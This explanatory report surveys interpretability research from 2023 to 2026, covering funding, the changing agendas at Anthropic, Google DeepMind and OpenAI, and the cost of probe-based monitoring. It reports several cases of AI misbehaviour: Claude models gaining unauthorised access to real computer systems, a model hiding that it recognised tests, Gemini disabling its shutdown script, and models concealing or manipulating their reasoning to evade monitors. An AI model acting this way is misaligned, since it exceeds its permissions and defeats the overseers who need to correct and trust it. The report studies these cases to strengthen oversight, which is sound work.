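That comparison is little help in estimating how much money the field has. Assuming an interpretability researcher costs $250,000 a year, 160–397 of them cost roughly $40–100 million a year. The grants in the dataset would pay for about four researchers for a year. Most of the money must come from somewhere else, or from grants that the dataset puts in a different category. For example, $326 million is listed under "field-building", which covers funds and fellowships, and some of that probably pays people to learn interpretability. The dataset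 also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own researchers.

Adding the missing sources together wouldn't give a sensible total either, because some money would be counted twice. If a start-up raises $50 million from investors and spends $8 million on salaries and $2 million on computing in its first year, adding the three figures gives $60 million, although the company did only $10 million worth of work that year. Adding a university grant to the salaries it pays would also count the same money twice.

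The sources also measure different things:

- **Company payroll** is spending in a particular year, but AI companies don't usually publish it for individual research teams.
- **Compute** may have no market price if a company uses its own chips. Arb Research puts Google DeepMind's reported spending for 2024 at £1.3 billion, but notes that this leaves out most of the real cost, including the computing behind Gemini.
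- **Venture capital** arrives all at once and may last for years. Some of it pays for sales staff and offices.
- **Grants** can also cover several years, and funders don't always pay what they announce. The FTX Future Fund pledged about $160 million when it launched, but according to the dataset it had paid out only $18.7 million for AI safety when it collapsed in 2022.

The dataset separates venture capital from grants, which avoids one of these errors. But its venture total, which includes $50 million for Goodfire, omits the $150 million the company raised in February 2026, even though the dataset runs to June of that year.

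A better comparison would use each organisation's annual spending on interpretability, whoever provided the money. That still wouldn't show how much research an extra dollar could buy. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that a shortage of senior researchers limits hiring even when money is available, because each can supervise only a few juniors before quality suffers. Some large organisations also had headcount limits that kept them from hiring people they could have supervised.

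A big increase in funding might therefore raise salaries or computing budgets without adding many researchers. It could also change the kind of work people do. The organisations MATS interviewed mostly wanted people who could quickly run experiments on an existing agenda, while MATS thought the field might gain more from people who can set new agendas. If ambitious work depends more on people with new agendas, a shortage of them could limit it even if funders were willing to pay for it.

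### What a better count would need

Google DeepMind's question can be answered, and a few employers could supply much of the information. Anthropic, Goodfire and Transluce account for two-thirds of the people in the seven groups above, and all three do both kinds of work. Each could report how many researchers it has and how they divided their time between the two kinds over the past year, without revealing what any project was about.

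Answers about different projects would be comparable only if they used the same categories. Each project's lead could say what result would count as success and whether the team would continue if the work never beat a simpler method on a practical task. Two people who didn't know which organisation ran the project could then sort the answers independently. If they often disagreed, the categories would need revising before anyone relied on the totals.

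Universities have too many small groups to ask them all, so a survey could instead take a random sample of recent interpretability papers and ask the people who wrote them how much of their time goes to the subject. People who wrote more papers would be more likely to be included, so the estimate would have to give them less weight. The survey should also ask who pays each person's salary, which would link researchers to funding without adding up incompatible budgets.

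A single survey would show only the current balance. Repeating it every year with the same questions would show whether researchers were moving towards pragmatic work, and their answers about who pays their salaries would show whether those who moved had also changed funders.

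## How research agendas changed at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, 2023 to 2026

Nobody has surveyed interpretability researchers year after year, but papers, posts and job advertisements from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI show how each lab's stated goals changed. Those goals may differ from what the lab's researchers worked on. The dates are still useful, because an event can't have caused a change that came before it.

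### Anthropic: from dictionaries to audits

Anthropic's team began with an ambitious aim, stated on its research website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. It would try to turn language models into computer programs that people could understand. The main obstacle was that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. *Circuits Updates — May 2023* reports that researchers were working on this problem with dictionary learning, the technique behind sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In October 2023 they published a dictionary of features from a one-layer language model.

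A failure with simpler networks helped to set this course, according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2024), a set of research notes. Researchers had first tried dictionary learning on tiny networks that recognise handwritten digits, expecting these to be easier than language models. They found features for different ways of drawing each digit, but couldn't tell whether these were the network's real features or just clusters of similar images. They eventually gave up on digits and turned to language models.

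They had also trained models whose neurons rarely activate, hoping that each neuron would then stand for one concept, but the models found other ways to mix concepts. One neuron responded weakly to personal pronouns and strongly to the "m" in "diplomacy", and the model used the strength of the response to tell them apart. A single neuron can represent three concepts this way, using the values 1, 2 and 3. If the next layer turns the neuron's value *x* into the scores *x*, 3*x* − 3 and 5*x* − 8, the first score is highest when *x* is 1, the second when *x* is 2 and the third when *x* is 3. After finding examples like these, the team put less effort into training models with sparse activations and more into interpreting ordinary ones. OpenAI later pursued training interpretable models, but made the connections between neurons sparse rather than their activity.

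By January 2024 Anthropic had applied dictionary learning to models with billions of weights and found features that respond to the same concept in many languages. In May it let the public talk to Golden Gate Claude, a model in which researchers had amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The demonstration lasted about a day, according to DeepScience, and the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

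A dictionary lists what a model represents, but not the steps it takes. A possible next step, described in the January notes, was to train small networks to predict a layer's output from its input. This made circuits much easier to analyse. In March 2025 Anthropic presented a tool for tracing circuits, which Fortune (2025) compared to the fMRI scans neuroscientists use. Amodei gave the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". Researchers had found only a few circuits, by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions.

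In the essay where Amodei set the 2027 goal, he admitted "still a gap from abstract theory to practical value". Anthropic had begun its exercises with planted flaws partly to close that gap. Later in 2025, Lindsey's team steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 during the model's audit. In 2026, Lindsey announced that the team would focus more on work likely to help safety within 18 months.

Anthropic now describes its interpretability research as "an evolving approach" that began with mapping mechanisms and increasingly applies the methods to real models. In several 2026 projects, it has tried to put a model's internal states into words. One of these is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic used in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 to find signs that the model had recognised it was being tested without saying so.

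In another project, researchers found what they call a global workspace, a small set of *verbalizable* concepts, which the model could put into words. These concepts carry information from one step of the model's reasoning to the next, even if they never appear in its output. "Texas" in the Dallas question is the kind of concept they mean, since the model needs it to reach "Austin" but may never write it.

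This work is partly pragmatic and partly ambitious. An auditor can use a description of an activation without knowing how the model computed it, but the workspace is a discovery about how models reason. Anthropic's stated purpose has changed more than its methods have. It still studies older tools such as SAEs, and its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes new research on them.

### Where the 2027 goal stands

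Amodei's essay came out on 24 April 2025, according to *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (Gülen, 2025). The essay's goal is that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei doesn't define a model problem, or say how many problems count as most or how many false alarms would be acceptable. It is also unclear whether "by 2027" means before the year begins or before it ends.

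Anthropic has defined some other goals more precisely than its interpretability goal. In February 2026 it set a goal of achieving world-class internal red-teaming (attacking its own safeguards to find weaknesses) by 1 January 2027. To meet the goal, its findings had to be more substantial overall than those it paid outsiders to produce. Its automated system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, and took a day or two where the outsiders had taken weeks or months. Anthropic's *Previous goals* lists the goal as completed on 6 October 2026. To declare the interpretability goal complete in the same way, the company would need a similar test, such as a collection of models with known flaws and a pass mark set in advance.

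In an update on 19 October 2026, Anthropic reported that interpretability methods had become an important part of its alignment assessments. This shows that Anthropic uses the methods regularly, but regular use doesn't prove that they are reliable.

The incidents of summer 2026 are evidence that Anthropic hasn't reached the goal. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic was evaluating the models without their usual cyber safeguards, and a misconfigured test environment had let them reach the internet. The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic later wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe, and that reliably identifying the most concerning behaviours before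 release is still difficult.

The goal was still unmet in late 2026, with about a year left on the more generous reading of the deadline. The missed problem was severe, and the testing Anthropic describes falls well short of reliable detection. However, a company could detect most problems and still miss one, and a failed audit doesn't show which of its methods was at fault. Anthropic's current description of the interpretability team's work doesn't mention the goal.

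### Google DeepMind: a gradual pivot

Google DeepMind's team took up SAEs soon after Anthropic's first results. In April 2024, *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (Nanda, 2024) introduced a set of short research notes and credited Anthropic's monthly updates with inspiring them. The team hoped that SAEs would provide a readable version of any activation, which would have made many other interpretability problems much easier.

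Google DeepMind now thinks that in the six months after Anthropic's October 2023 paper, it learned little about whether this was possible. It showed that SAEs still worked on frontier models and improved the SAEs' scores, but it learned more from trying to use them. For example, the team had predicted that probes built from SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, which was mostly false. It reported negative results in March 2025 (date from Longterm Wiki) and moved most of its effort elsewhere.

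Other signs of a pivot appeared months before the team announced one. Google DeepMind advertised jobs in a new Applied Interpretability subteam, which would use model internals to make models safer "in production". In interviews recorded in July 2025, Nanda explained why he no longer expected full reverse-engineering to work. Wiblin summarises the more modest hope as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and combining interpretability with other safety methods. By the time Nanda presented the pivot in a talk on 1 December 2025, the change had already taken most of a year.

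That same month, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and related tools for studying its Gemma 3 models. The collection includes skip-transcoders, which approximate how a layer turns its input into its output and so help researchers trace circuits. The release seems odd given that the team had just told researchers to try simpler methods first.

The most likely explanation is that the team had outside researchers in mind. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes Gemma Scope 2 as a way to enable interpretability work outside the company. The team had also said that SAEs were still good for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. Training the tools also takes time, so the team may have started before settling its new priorities. The release made SAE and circuit research easier for outsiders, while the team's advice discouraged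 many of them from starting with it.

In July 2026 Shah and Farquhar wrote that their wider safety team was "fully in the midgame" and focused more on getting its work into production. The interpretability researchers had helped add probes to Google's defences against misuse. This was complex because it involved many parts of the company's systems. They had also worked on *model forensics*, which investigates whether a model's suspicious behaviour has a harmful intention behind it or a more innocent cause, and on agents that look for differences in behaviour between two versions of a model.

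The team's plans now depend heavily on *chain of thought*, the reasoning steps that a reasoning model writes before it answers. Researchers had often dismissed this text because it can misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Google DeepMind argued that this happens mostly on easy tasks, which the model could do without writing anything, and that on a hard task the model needs the text to reason, so the text must contain information that matters to the result. The argument would fail for a model that could reason at length internally, and Shah and Farquhar call preparing for such models a key goal of their interpretability work.

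Farquhar and Shah (2026) write in the recruitment post *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that they have already done much of the easier research on chain of thought. They plan to do more on what to use when people can no longer read a model's chain of thought, including interpretability methods for models that reason in numbers rather than words. In December 2025 the interpretability team usually advised waiting until such models existed before studying them. The team has since had one to study, Google's DiffusionGemma, which passes strings of numbers between many of its internal steps as it writes.

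### OpenAI: reading the reasoning and rebuilding the network

OpenAI began the period by trying to automate interpretability. In May 2023 it used GPT-4 to write explanations of the neurons in GPT-2, then scored each explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activity on new text. Two months later it set up a "superalignment" team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then.

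OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. OpenAI said it would spread the work across its other research teams. Leike complained that the company had put products ahead of safety and that his team had struggled to get computing power.

Interpretability continued at OpenAI after the team closed. In June 2024 Gao and his colleagues published an SAE with 16 million features, trained on GPT-4. They had probably done most of this work before May, so it says little about what happened afterwards. The publications of late 2025 are better evidence:

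- On 13 November, OpenAI published its work on sparse circuits. It planned to explain more of the models' behaviour and to reduce the cost, either by extracting sparse circuits from ordinary models or by finding cheaper ways to train sparse ones.
- On 1 December, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, described using SAEs to study why a model misbehaves. Their earlier method compared a model before and after harmful training and picked out the features that had changed most.
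- On 18 December, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced tests of how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning.

Some people worked on more than one of these approaches. Dan Mossing contributed to both the sparse circuits study and the SAE study. Bowen Baker worked on sparse circuits and was a senior contributor to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several labs.

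Chain-of-thought monitoring is nevertheless OpenAI's larger commitment. In *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), the company's chief scientist, Pachocki, called it OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking how its alignment training generalises. The idea is to reward a model for its results without rewarding or penalising its reasoning, so that training gives it no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. When OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, it hid the model's reasoning from users, partly to avoid pressure to make that reasoning look good. Pachocki says a secondary reason was to stop others from using the reasoning to train copies.

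OpenAI already uses the monitors on its largest reinforcement learning runs, according to its undated job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability*. When a monitor detects misbehaviour, researchers correct the rewards or the training tasks instead of training the model to pass the monitor's checks.

Pachocki also warns that OpenAI can rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any reasoning down. Pachocki hopes to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that have direct access to a network's internals.

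He doesn't mention sparse circuits. He compares the study of AI to neuroscience, in which researchers can learn about small mechanisms but can't fully describe what the whole system does. He is much less hopeful than Gao about full understanding, but one essay doesn't show that OpenAI has stopped funding Gao's work. In a copy of an undated advertisement for an interpretability job, OpenAI asks for research with "demonstrable usefulness and/or long-term scalability", which is compatible with both views.

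### Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs

Other large developers appear to publish much less about what they want from interpretability. Joshua Saxe of Meta co-authored *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, but one researcher's participation does not establish a company agenda. xAI has said little in public about its goals for interpretability research.

Chinese companies contribute in another way, by publishing the weights of their models. Goodfire has trained SAEs on DeepSeek's R1, and other outside researchers have used Alibaba's Qwen models to study verbalizable concepts. Because academics and start-ups study the models they can get, a lab can have a large influence on interpretability without employing many interpretability researchers.

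### Which explanations fit the dates

Each lab has given its own reasons for changing direction. Other explanations are possible, and the dates help with some of them.

| Change | Stated reason | Rival explanation | What the dates suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic adopts dictionary learning, 2023 | Single neurons mix concepts | Other approaches had failed | Both fit, and both are technical |
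| Anthropic moves towards audits, 2025–26 | Theory had few practical uses | New models needed better tests before release | Both fit |
| Google DeepMind moves away from SAEs, 2025 | Poor results on practical tasks | Google needed safeguards for its products | Both fit |
| Google DeepMind announces its pivot, December 2025 | Slow progress and more interesting models | Product needs | New behaviour strengthened a change already under way |
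| OpenAI closes its superalignment team, 2024 | Spreading the work across the company | Its leaders had left | The departures came first |
| OpenAI relies on chain-of-thought monitoring, by 2026 | Reasoning models write down their working | Staff losses in 2024 | The new kind of model fits better |
| Google DeepMind and OpenAI prepare for unreadable reasoning, 2026 | Models may stop reasoning in readable text | The incidents of 2026 | The worry is older than the incidents |

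The incidents of 2026 explain the least about why these agendas changed, because the changes began earlier. Anthropic had tested its tools on planted flaws by April 2025, and Google DeepMind had announced its pivot by the end of that year. In November 2025, OpenAI called it "brittle" to rely fully on chain of thought. The incidents may have made this work more urgent, but the changes Anthropic describes making in response are mostly to its tests and training. For example, it added a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, to see whether a model would break the rules.

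Staff departures clearly explain why OpenAI closed a team, but they explain its later research less convincingly. Pachocki says the company saw the potential of monitoring when it first developed reasoning models, and he dates the first promising results to mid-2023, before the departures. He gave this account in retrospect and while still at the company, but it is consistent with the September 2024 release of o1-preview with its reasoning hidden.

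New model behaviour can't be the main reason Google DeepMind moved away from SAEs, because the team's best example, Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, appeared about six months after the negative results. New behaviour helps explain why the team then turned to auditing and forensics, since researchers had few models with suspicious behaviour to investigate before 2025.

The influence of product needs is the hardest to assess. Google DeepMind was recruiting people to work on production models in the same year that it reported disappointing SAE results, so the dates can't separate the effects of the two. The need for safeguards may explain why the company judged tools by their practical use, but not why it chose probes over SAEs. The test results explain that choice, and if SAEs had performed better, the company might now be using them to protect Gemini.

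The same reasoning applies to Anthropic. Amodei worried about practical value before the Sonnet 4.5 audit, but Anthropic was already releasing models and assessing their safety. The published record doesn't show whether researchers moved towards audits because they wanted to or because their colleagues needed help with the next release. Internal staffing requests would be much better evidence than public posts.

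### One purpose, different methods

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have converged on a goal for interpretability. In 2023 Anthropic was trying to turn a network into a readable program, and OpenAI was trying to explain neurons one by one. By 2026 all three labs wanted to catch dangerous behaviour in real models, and they used the models' internals for at least part of that work.

The three labs also agree that readable reasoning is valuable. Researchers from all three contributed to *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, and according to the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, all three have discussed monitorability in the documents they publish with new models. Anthropic has changed its training to make models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. Some of this agreement probably spreads through personal connections. Farquhar and Shah say that many of the outside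 researchers their team has advised now work at Anthropic and OpenAI, and believe that Google DeepMind's pivot significantly influenced interpretability research elsewhere.

The three labs still use different methods. Anthropic puts the most visible effort into translating internal states into words, and continues to use SAEs. Google DeepMind favours probes, forensics and preparation for models that don't reason in text. OpenAI relies most on reading the reasoning that models write out, and has made the clearest commitment to building a network that people can fully understand.

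Farquhar and Shah also say their team focuses more than its rivals on much more capable future systems and on producing the technical evidence that governance needs. They were trying to attract recruits, so they had a reason to stress what was distinctive about the team. But they admit that this focus probably made them late to useful work on present models.

This variety of agendas protects the field less than it seems to, because all three labs currently depend to some extent on models writing their reasoning in readable language. If models stop doing so, all three labs will, at about the same time, need other ways to check them. That would increase demand for tools that use models' internals, but it wouldn't necessarily help ambitious research, because a lab with a model to release in a few months would probably want a better probe first.

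## What interpretability is worth to an AI company in sales and reputation

The dates when the labs changed direction don't show whether they did so for scientific reasons or to meet product needs. Another approach is to ask what a company gains from interpretability, and from which kind. Interpretability might help it spend less on monitoring, fix faulty models sooner, or win customers who need reasons for a model's decisions. It might also help the company hire researchers, satisfy regulators and earn the public's trust.

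### Cheaper monitoring

The best-documented gain is that interpretability makes it cheaper to detect users who ask for help with cyberattacks or weapons. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) warn in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that having a second language model read everything could double a company's costs if that model is as capable as the first. A probe costs far less because it reuses activations the first model has already computed. In their tests on cyberattack prompts, the best probes were about as accurate as a second Gemini model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

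Combining the probe with the second model worked better still. In the two-neuron toy layer, the probe scored the exam prompt 25 and the shopping prompt 0. A combined system might rely on the probe for scores below 5 or above 20 and use the second model only for scores in between. For Gemini, such a system made fewer errors than the second model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide.

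Anthropic reports a similar saving. Its first classifiers for blocking dangerous requests added 23.7% to computing costs. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a newer system in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges on for a closer check. This system adds only about 1% to computing costs and refuses about 500 harmless requests per million, down from about 3,800, so paying customers have less reason to complain.

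Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on computing to run its model. The published ratios then give these rough costs:

| Monitoring system | Added cost per year |
|---|---|
| A second, equally capable model reads everything | Up to $100 million |
| Anthropic's first classifiers | $23.7 million |
| Gemini probe, with a second model for unclear cases | About $2 million |
| Anthropic's newer system | About $1 million |
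| Gemini probe alone | Less than $10,000 |

These systems look for different things, so the table shows the scale of the savings, not which system is best. Moving from Anthropic's first system to its newer one would save $22.7 million, enough to pay about 90 researchers $250,000 each. But some of that saving comes from checking in two stages, which would also work with a small ordinary classifier in place of the probe. A company also doesn't need 90 researchers to build a probe, as the Gemini paper has only seven authors.

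Probes are cheaper, but they also have weaknesses. Those trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because averaging over a long text hides a short harmful passage. If 10 words in a 1,000-word prompt score 25 each and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.25. Kramár and colleagues got better results by using the highest scores instead of the average, but their techniques did little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

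*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) tests monitors that flag conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. With false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. If 1,000 of a million conversations were high-stakes, either monitor would raise about 10,000 false alarms, and the probe would miss 570 high-stakes conversations while the language model would miss 450. Those error rates may be acceptable for a first filter, but not for a system that blocks users by itself.

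A company that wants cheaper monitoring has reason to fund pragmatic work almost exclusively. Linear probes date from 2016, and training one doesn't require understanding the model, though Anthropic says its probes build on its interpretability research. Simpler methods are also more likely to be adopted. Google DeepMind says, "If your thing is too complicated, no one will use it," and every extra part of a production system is another place for bugs.

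### Debugging before release

A company also gains if researchers find a model's faults before its customers do. Steering helped Anthropic keep testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 after the model had learned to recognise the tests. Anthropic had earlier practised on a model with a planted goal. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* reports that three of the four teams found the goal, using SAEs, attacks on the model's behaviour and analysis of its training data.

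This shows that SAEs can contribute to an investigation, but not how much longer the teams would have needed without them, which a company would have to know to put a price on the tools.

When debugging a model, companies favour whichever method finds the answer soonest. When Gemini disabled its shutdown script, the quickest way to find out why was to read the model's reasoning. Ambitious research can still benefit from the demand for debugging, since auditors now use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which came from such research. But a company that needs an answer before next month's release has little reason to start another research programme as large as the one behind SAEs.

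### Customers who need reasons

In 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to create a "unique advantage", especially in industries where the ability to explain decisions is valuable. He gives mortgage assessment as an example of a blocked use, because the law requires lenders to give reasons for their decisions. He also thinks companies avoid AI in high-stakes finance and safety-critical work because they can't put firm limits on its mistakes. In biology, models predict DNA and protein data well, but scientists often can't learn anything from the patterns the models find.

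These customers need different kinds of explanation. A short list of the main factors may be enough for a mortgage applicant, depending on the law. A chemical plant operator would want assurance that a model won't make a rare but disastrous mistake, which requires an explanation that also covers rare cases. The need for such explanations is probably the strongest commercial argument for ambitious interpretability work.

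Amodei was describing a plan, and partly trying to provoke his competitors into investing too. To show that the plan had worked, Anthropic would need to identify contracts it won, or higher prices it charged, because it could explain its models. Growth in total revenue wouldn't be enough, since customers have many other reasons to choose a model. The monitoring figures are evidence of lower costs, not of extra sales. Revenue from interpretability should be easier to trace at a start-up such as Goodfire, which sells it directly.

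The plan also conflicts with Amodei's wish for the whole scientific community to work on interpretability. If Anthropic publishes its methods, competitors can copy them, and the advantage won't be unique for long. Anthropic might keep an edge through tools it has trained on its own models, whose weights outsiders can't inspect.

### Recruits and regulators

Ambitious work may help a company most in recruitment. Google DeepMind says interpretability researchers, including its own, are biased towards fancy techniques. If it is also right that curiosity-driven science appeals to them, a company that lets people pursue deep questions could attract some researchers who would otherwise work elsewhere.

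Companies use their research to recruit. Anthropic included a post about open roles in its interpretability team's April 2024 research notes, and Amodei's essay also mentions vacancies. But advertisements show only that a company wants applicants, not that its research attracts them. Better evidence would be the reasons candidates give for accepting a job, or whether they take lower pay to join a more ambitious team.

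Regulators are more likely to reward pragmatic work, because they can ask whether a company used a tool before release but can't easily judge a half-finished theory. Amodei says his proposed disclosure law would make it clearer which companies are behaving responsibly. Anthropic already used interpretability in its audits and would probably compare well, so it has an interest in the proposal, though the proposal may still be right.

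### Golden Gate Claude

The clearest example of research becoming publicity is Golden Gate Claude, a model that constantly talked about the Golden Gate Bridge. On 21 May 2024, Anthropic published a paper about the millions of features it had found in Claude 3 Sonnet. Two days later, according to *Timeline of Claude*, the company released Golden Gate Claude to the public.

Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* gives examples of what users could expect. The model would suggest spending $10 on the toll to drive across the Golden Gate Bridge, and when asked for a love story, it would write about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic said it wanted to "let people see the impact our interpretability work can have". Its news page listed the research under "Interpretability" and the demonstration under "Product".

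The demonstration was good publicity because people could see the effect without knowing what an SAE was. It was also real evidence that the feature influenced the model's behaviour, though much weaker evidence about safety. Anthropic said that the same technique could change features related to deception or dangerous code, and might make models safer with further research. But deception is harder to recognise than talk about a bridge. The demonstration also didn't show that an SAE was necessary, as a steering vector made from a few prompts might have produced much the same obsession.

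This kind of publicity helps ambitious researchers with something striking to show much more than it helps those who spend months testing whether an explanation is complete.

### Casper's complaint and the replies

Stephen Casper, who had urged the field to judge its tools as engineers would, criticised how Anthropic promoted the paper. Before it came out, he had listed ten things it might achieve and given each a probability. In *EIS XIII* (scasper, 2024), he judged that it had achieved three. In his view, it had not, for example, shown that SAEs could compete with other methods at finding and removing a harmful behaviour.

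He scored the paper at −0.74, which is its 3 achievements minus the 3.74 he had expected, the sum of his probabilities for every possible achievement he considered. A shortfall of less than one achievement is weak evidence that the paper underperformed. He made a stronger point about which achievements were missing.

Casper called the experiments brilliant but thought the paper relied on hand-picked examples and made claims that were too general. He complained that Anthropic didn't submit such work to peer review, that its employees promoted every new result, and that it seemed to have arranged for a *New York Times* article to appear with the paper. He was starting to wonder whether "safety washing", or doing safety research for show, explained the team's agenda better than practical safety did.

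Casper also blamed Anthropic's publicity for a false claim by the venture capital firm a16z, which had told the UK Parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. Cody Rushing replied that the error was a16z's, because Anthropic's researchers had been clear that much remained to be done. Nanda agreed and accused a16z of lying to governments. Casper agreed that these points were basically fair, but still thought sweeping claims about SAEs had probably contributed to the misconception. Golden Gate Claude can't have been responsible, because a16z made its claim before that demonstration.

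Other replies were divided. Chris Leong thought it was important to learn whether SAEs worked on large models, which independent researchers couldn't test, and saw some value in eye-catching results that got people excited about the field. He said he would be more inclined to agree with Casper if Anthropic didn't make significant progress on testing the method's robustness within a year. Ryan Greenblatt found the work useful but overrated, and thought the team could do more to keep people from overrating it. He considered this especially bad in a field that is supposed to detect subtle dangers. Aaron Scher wanted ordinary benchmarks, such as a test of whether adjusting a feature for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) changed the model's sycophancy score.

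In later audits, Anthropic used its interpretability tools to look for problems in its own models, which counts against the idea that the research was only for show. The audits only partly address Casper's complaint that SAEs hadn't beaten simpler methods. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, vectors made from pairs of prompts worked about as well as SAEs.

### Whether companies hide bad results

If companies do interpretability research mainly for their reputations, we would expect them to publish striking demonstrations and few negative results. Anthropic's Golden Gate Claude fits this prediction, but Google DeepMind published disappointing results for sparse autoencoders in 2025 and later admitted to "significant tactical errors" in its own research on them.

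This is a fairly easy test, because the best-known demonstration of SAEs was Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge one, so the bad news also reflected on a competitor's work. Publishing bad news about a company's own safeguards is a harder test. Google had already put probes into Gemini when Kramár and colleagues reported that adaptive attacks still worked. Anthropic also described the kinds of attack that had got past its earlier classifiers, although it did so while announcing a better system.

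Admitting failure may also improve a company's reputation, at least among the researchers it wants to hire. But an explanation that fits both hiding failures and publishing them predicts very little. A more useful version would predict that companies admit problems in technical papers and leave them out of public announcements. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about Anthropic's tool for describing activations in words, complains that the press release left out three structural problems that the paper acknowledged.

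One blogger's reading of one press release can't establish a pattern. A better test would be to list the limitations in each company's interpretability papers and count how many appear in its announcements. This would still miss failures left out of the papers, which only the companies could disclose.

### What a denial can show

Google DeepMind's team denies that it changed course to prove itself useful to Google, and cites its autonomy. The denial is weak evidence because a team under pressure would probably say the same thing. For example, 99% of teams under no pressure might deny it, and 90% of teams under pressure might too. In that case, a reader who thought there was a 50% chance that the team was under pressure should lower that only to about 48%.

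The team's recommendations are somewhat better evidence of its aims. It mostly recommends proxy tasks, which it distinguishes from *applied interpretability*, where researchers try to solve a real task today, such as monitoring for misuse. If the team had mainly wanted to impress Google, it would more likely have told everyone to work on products.

Google has still benefited from the team's skills. Nanda and Shah co-wrote the Gemini probe paper, which came out the month after the post. Pressure can also exist without instructions, and researchers may not notice it. For example, a company can let a team choose its own projects but give it more staff when those projects help a product. Staffing records would therefore be better evidence than another denial, especially if they showed whether Google kept funding interpretability projects that had no prospect of helping Gemini.

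## Venture-funded interpretability companies and what investors expect

A start-up that sells interpretability eventually has to make money from it, whereas a frontier lab can keep an interpretability team that earns nothing in order to attract recruits or improve its reputation. Most of the evidence about how venture funding works in this field comes from Goodfire, the largest of these start-ups.

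### Three rounds in 18 months

Goodfire has announced $207 million of investment since 2024.

| Date | Amount | Lead investor | What Goodfire offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Tools to understand, edit and debug a model |
| April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Ember, a platform for reading and changing a model's internal states |
| February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital | A "model design environment" for training, monitoring and scientific discovery |

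Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, compared steering a model's output to brain surgery and said it could reduce the need for expensive retraining. Two of Goodfire's three founders, Eric Ho and Dan Balsam, came from a recruitment software company. The third, Tom McGrath, had founded DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. They set Goodfire up as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits.

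Anthropic became an investor in Goodfire's second round, which SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) dates to April 2025. In *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Goodfire promised customers "direct, programmable access" to what happens inside a model. The Arc Institute, an early partner, was using Goodfire's tools to look for biological concepts in its DNA model, Evo 2.

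By its third funding round, Goodfire wanted to shape models during training. Its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* calls this "intentional design" and reports halving one language model's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). The 2024 announcement had already promised model editing, so Goodfire has changed when it intervenes more than what it aims to do.

McGrath explains the method in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published on the day of the third round. His example is a text in which a model does simple maths while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's maths but also teaches it to talk like a pirate all the time.

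Suppose this training would push the activations of the two-neuron toy layer by (7, 1), and an SAE splits the push into (4, −3) for maths and (3, 4) for pirate talk. An engineer who wants to keep only the maths can't simply delete (3, 4), because training still rewards pirate talk and the model learns another way to represent it. McGrath says other algorithms avoid this problem, but that Goodfire's can so far shape only relatively simple behaviours.

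### What a tenfold return would take

Goodfire announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, but didn't specify whether the valuation includes the new money. If it does, the investors bought 12% of the company. If it doesn't, the company was worth $1.4 billion after the round and they bought about 10.7%.

If investors put in $150 million, own 12% of the company and hope for ten times their money, their stake must be worth $1.5 billion and the whole company $12.5 billion. If buyers value the company at ten times its yearly revenue, it needs revenue of $1.25 billion a year. At five times revenue it needs $2.5 billion, and at twenty times it needs $625 million. These multiples are illustrative, and the calculation ignores dilution, which reduces existing investors' percentage ownership when a company sells new shares.

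Venture investors seek tenfold returns because many start-ups fail. A fund that invested equally in five companies, made ten times its money on one and lost everything on the others would only double its money overall.

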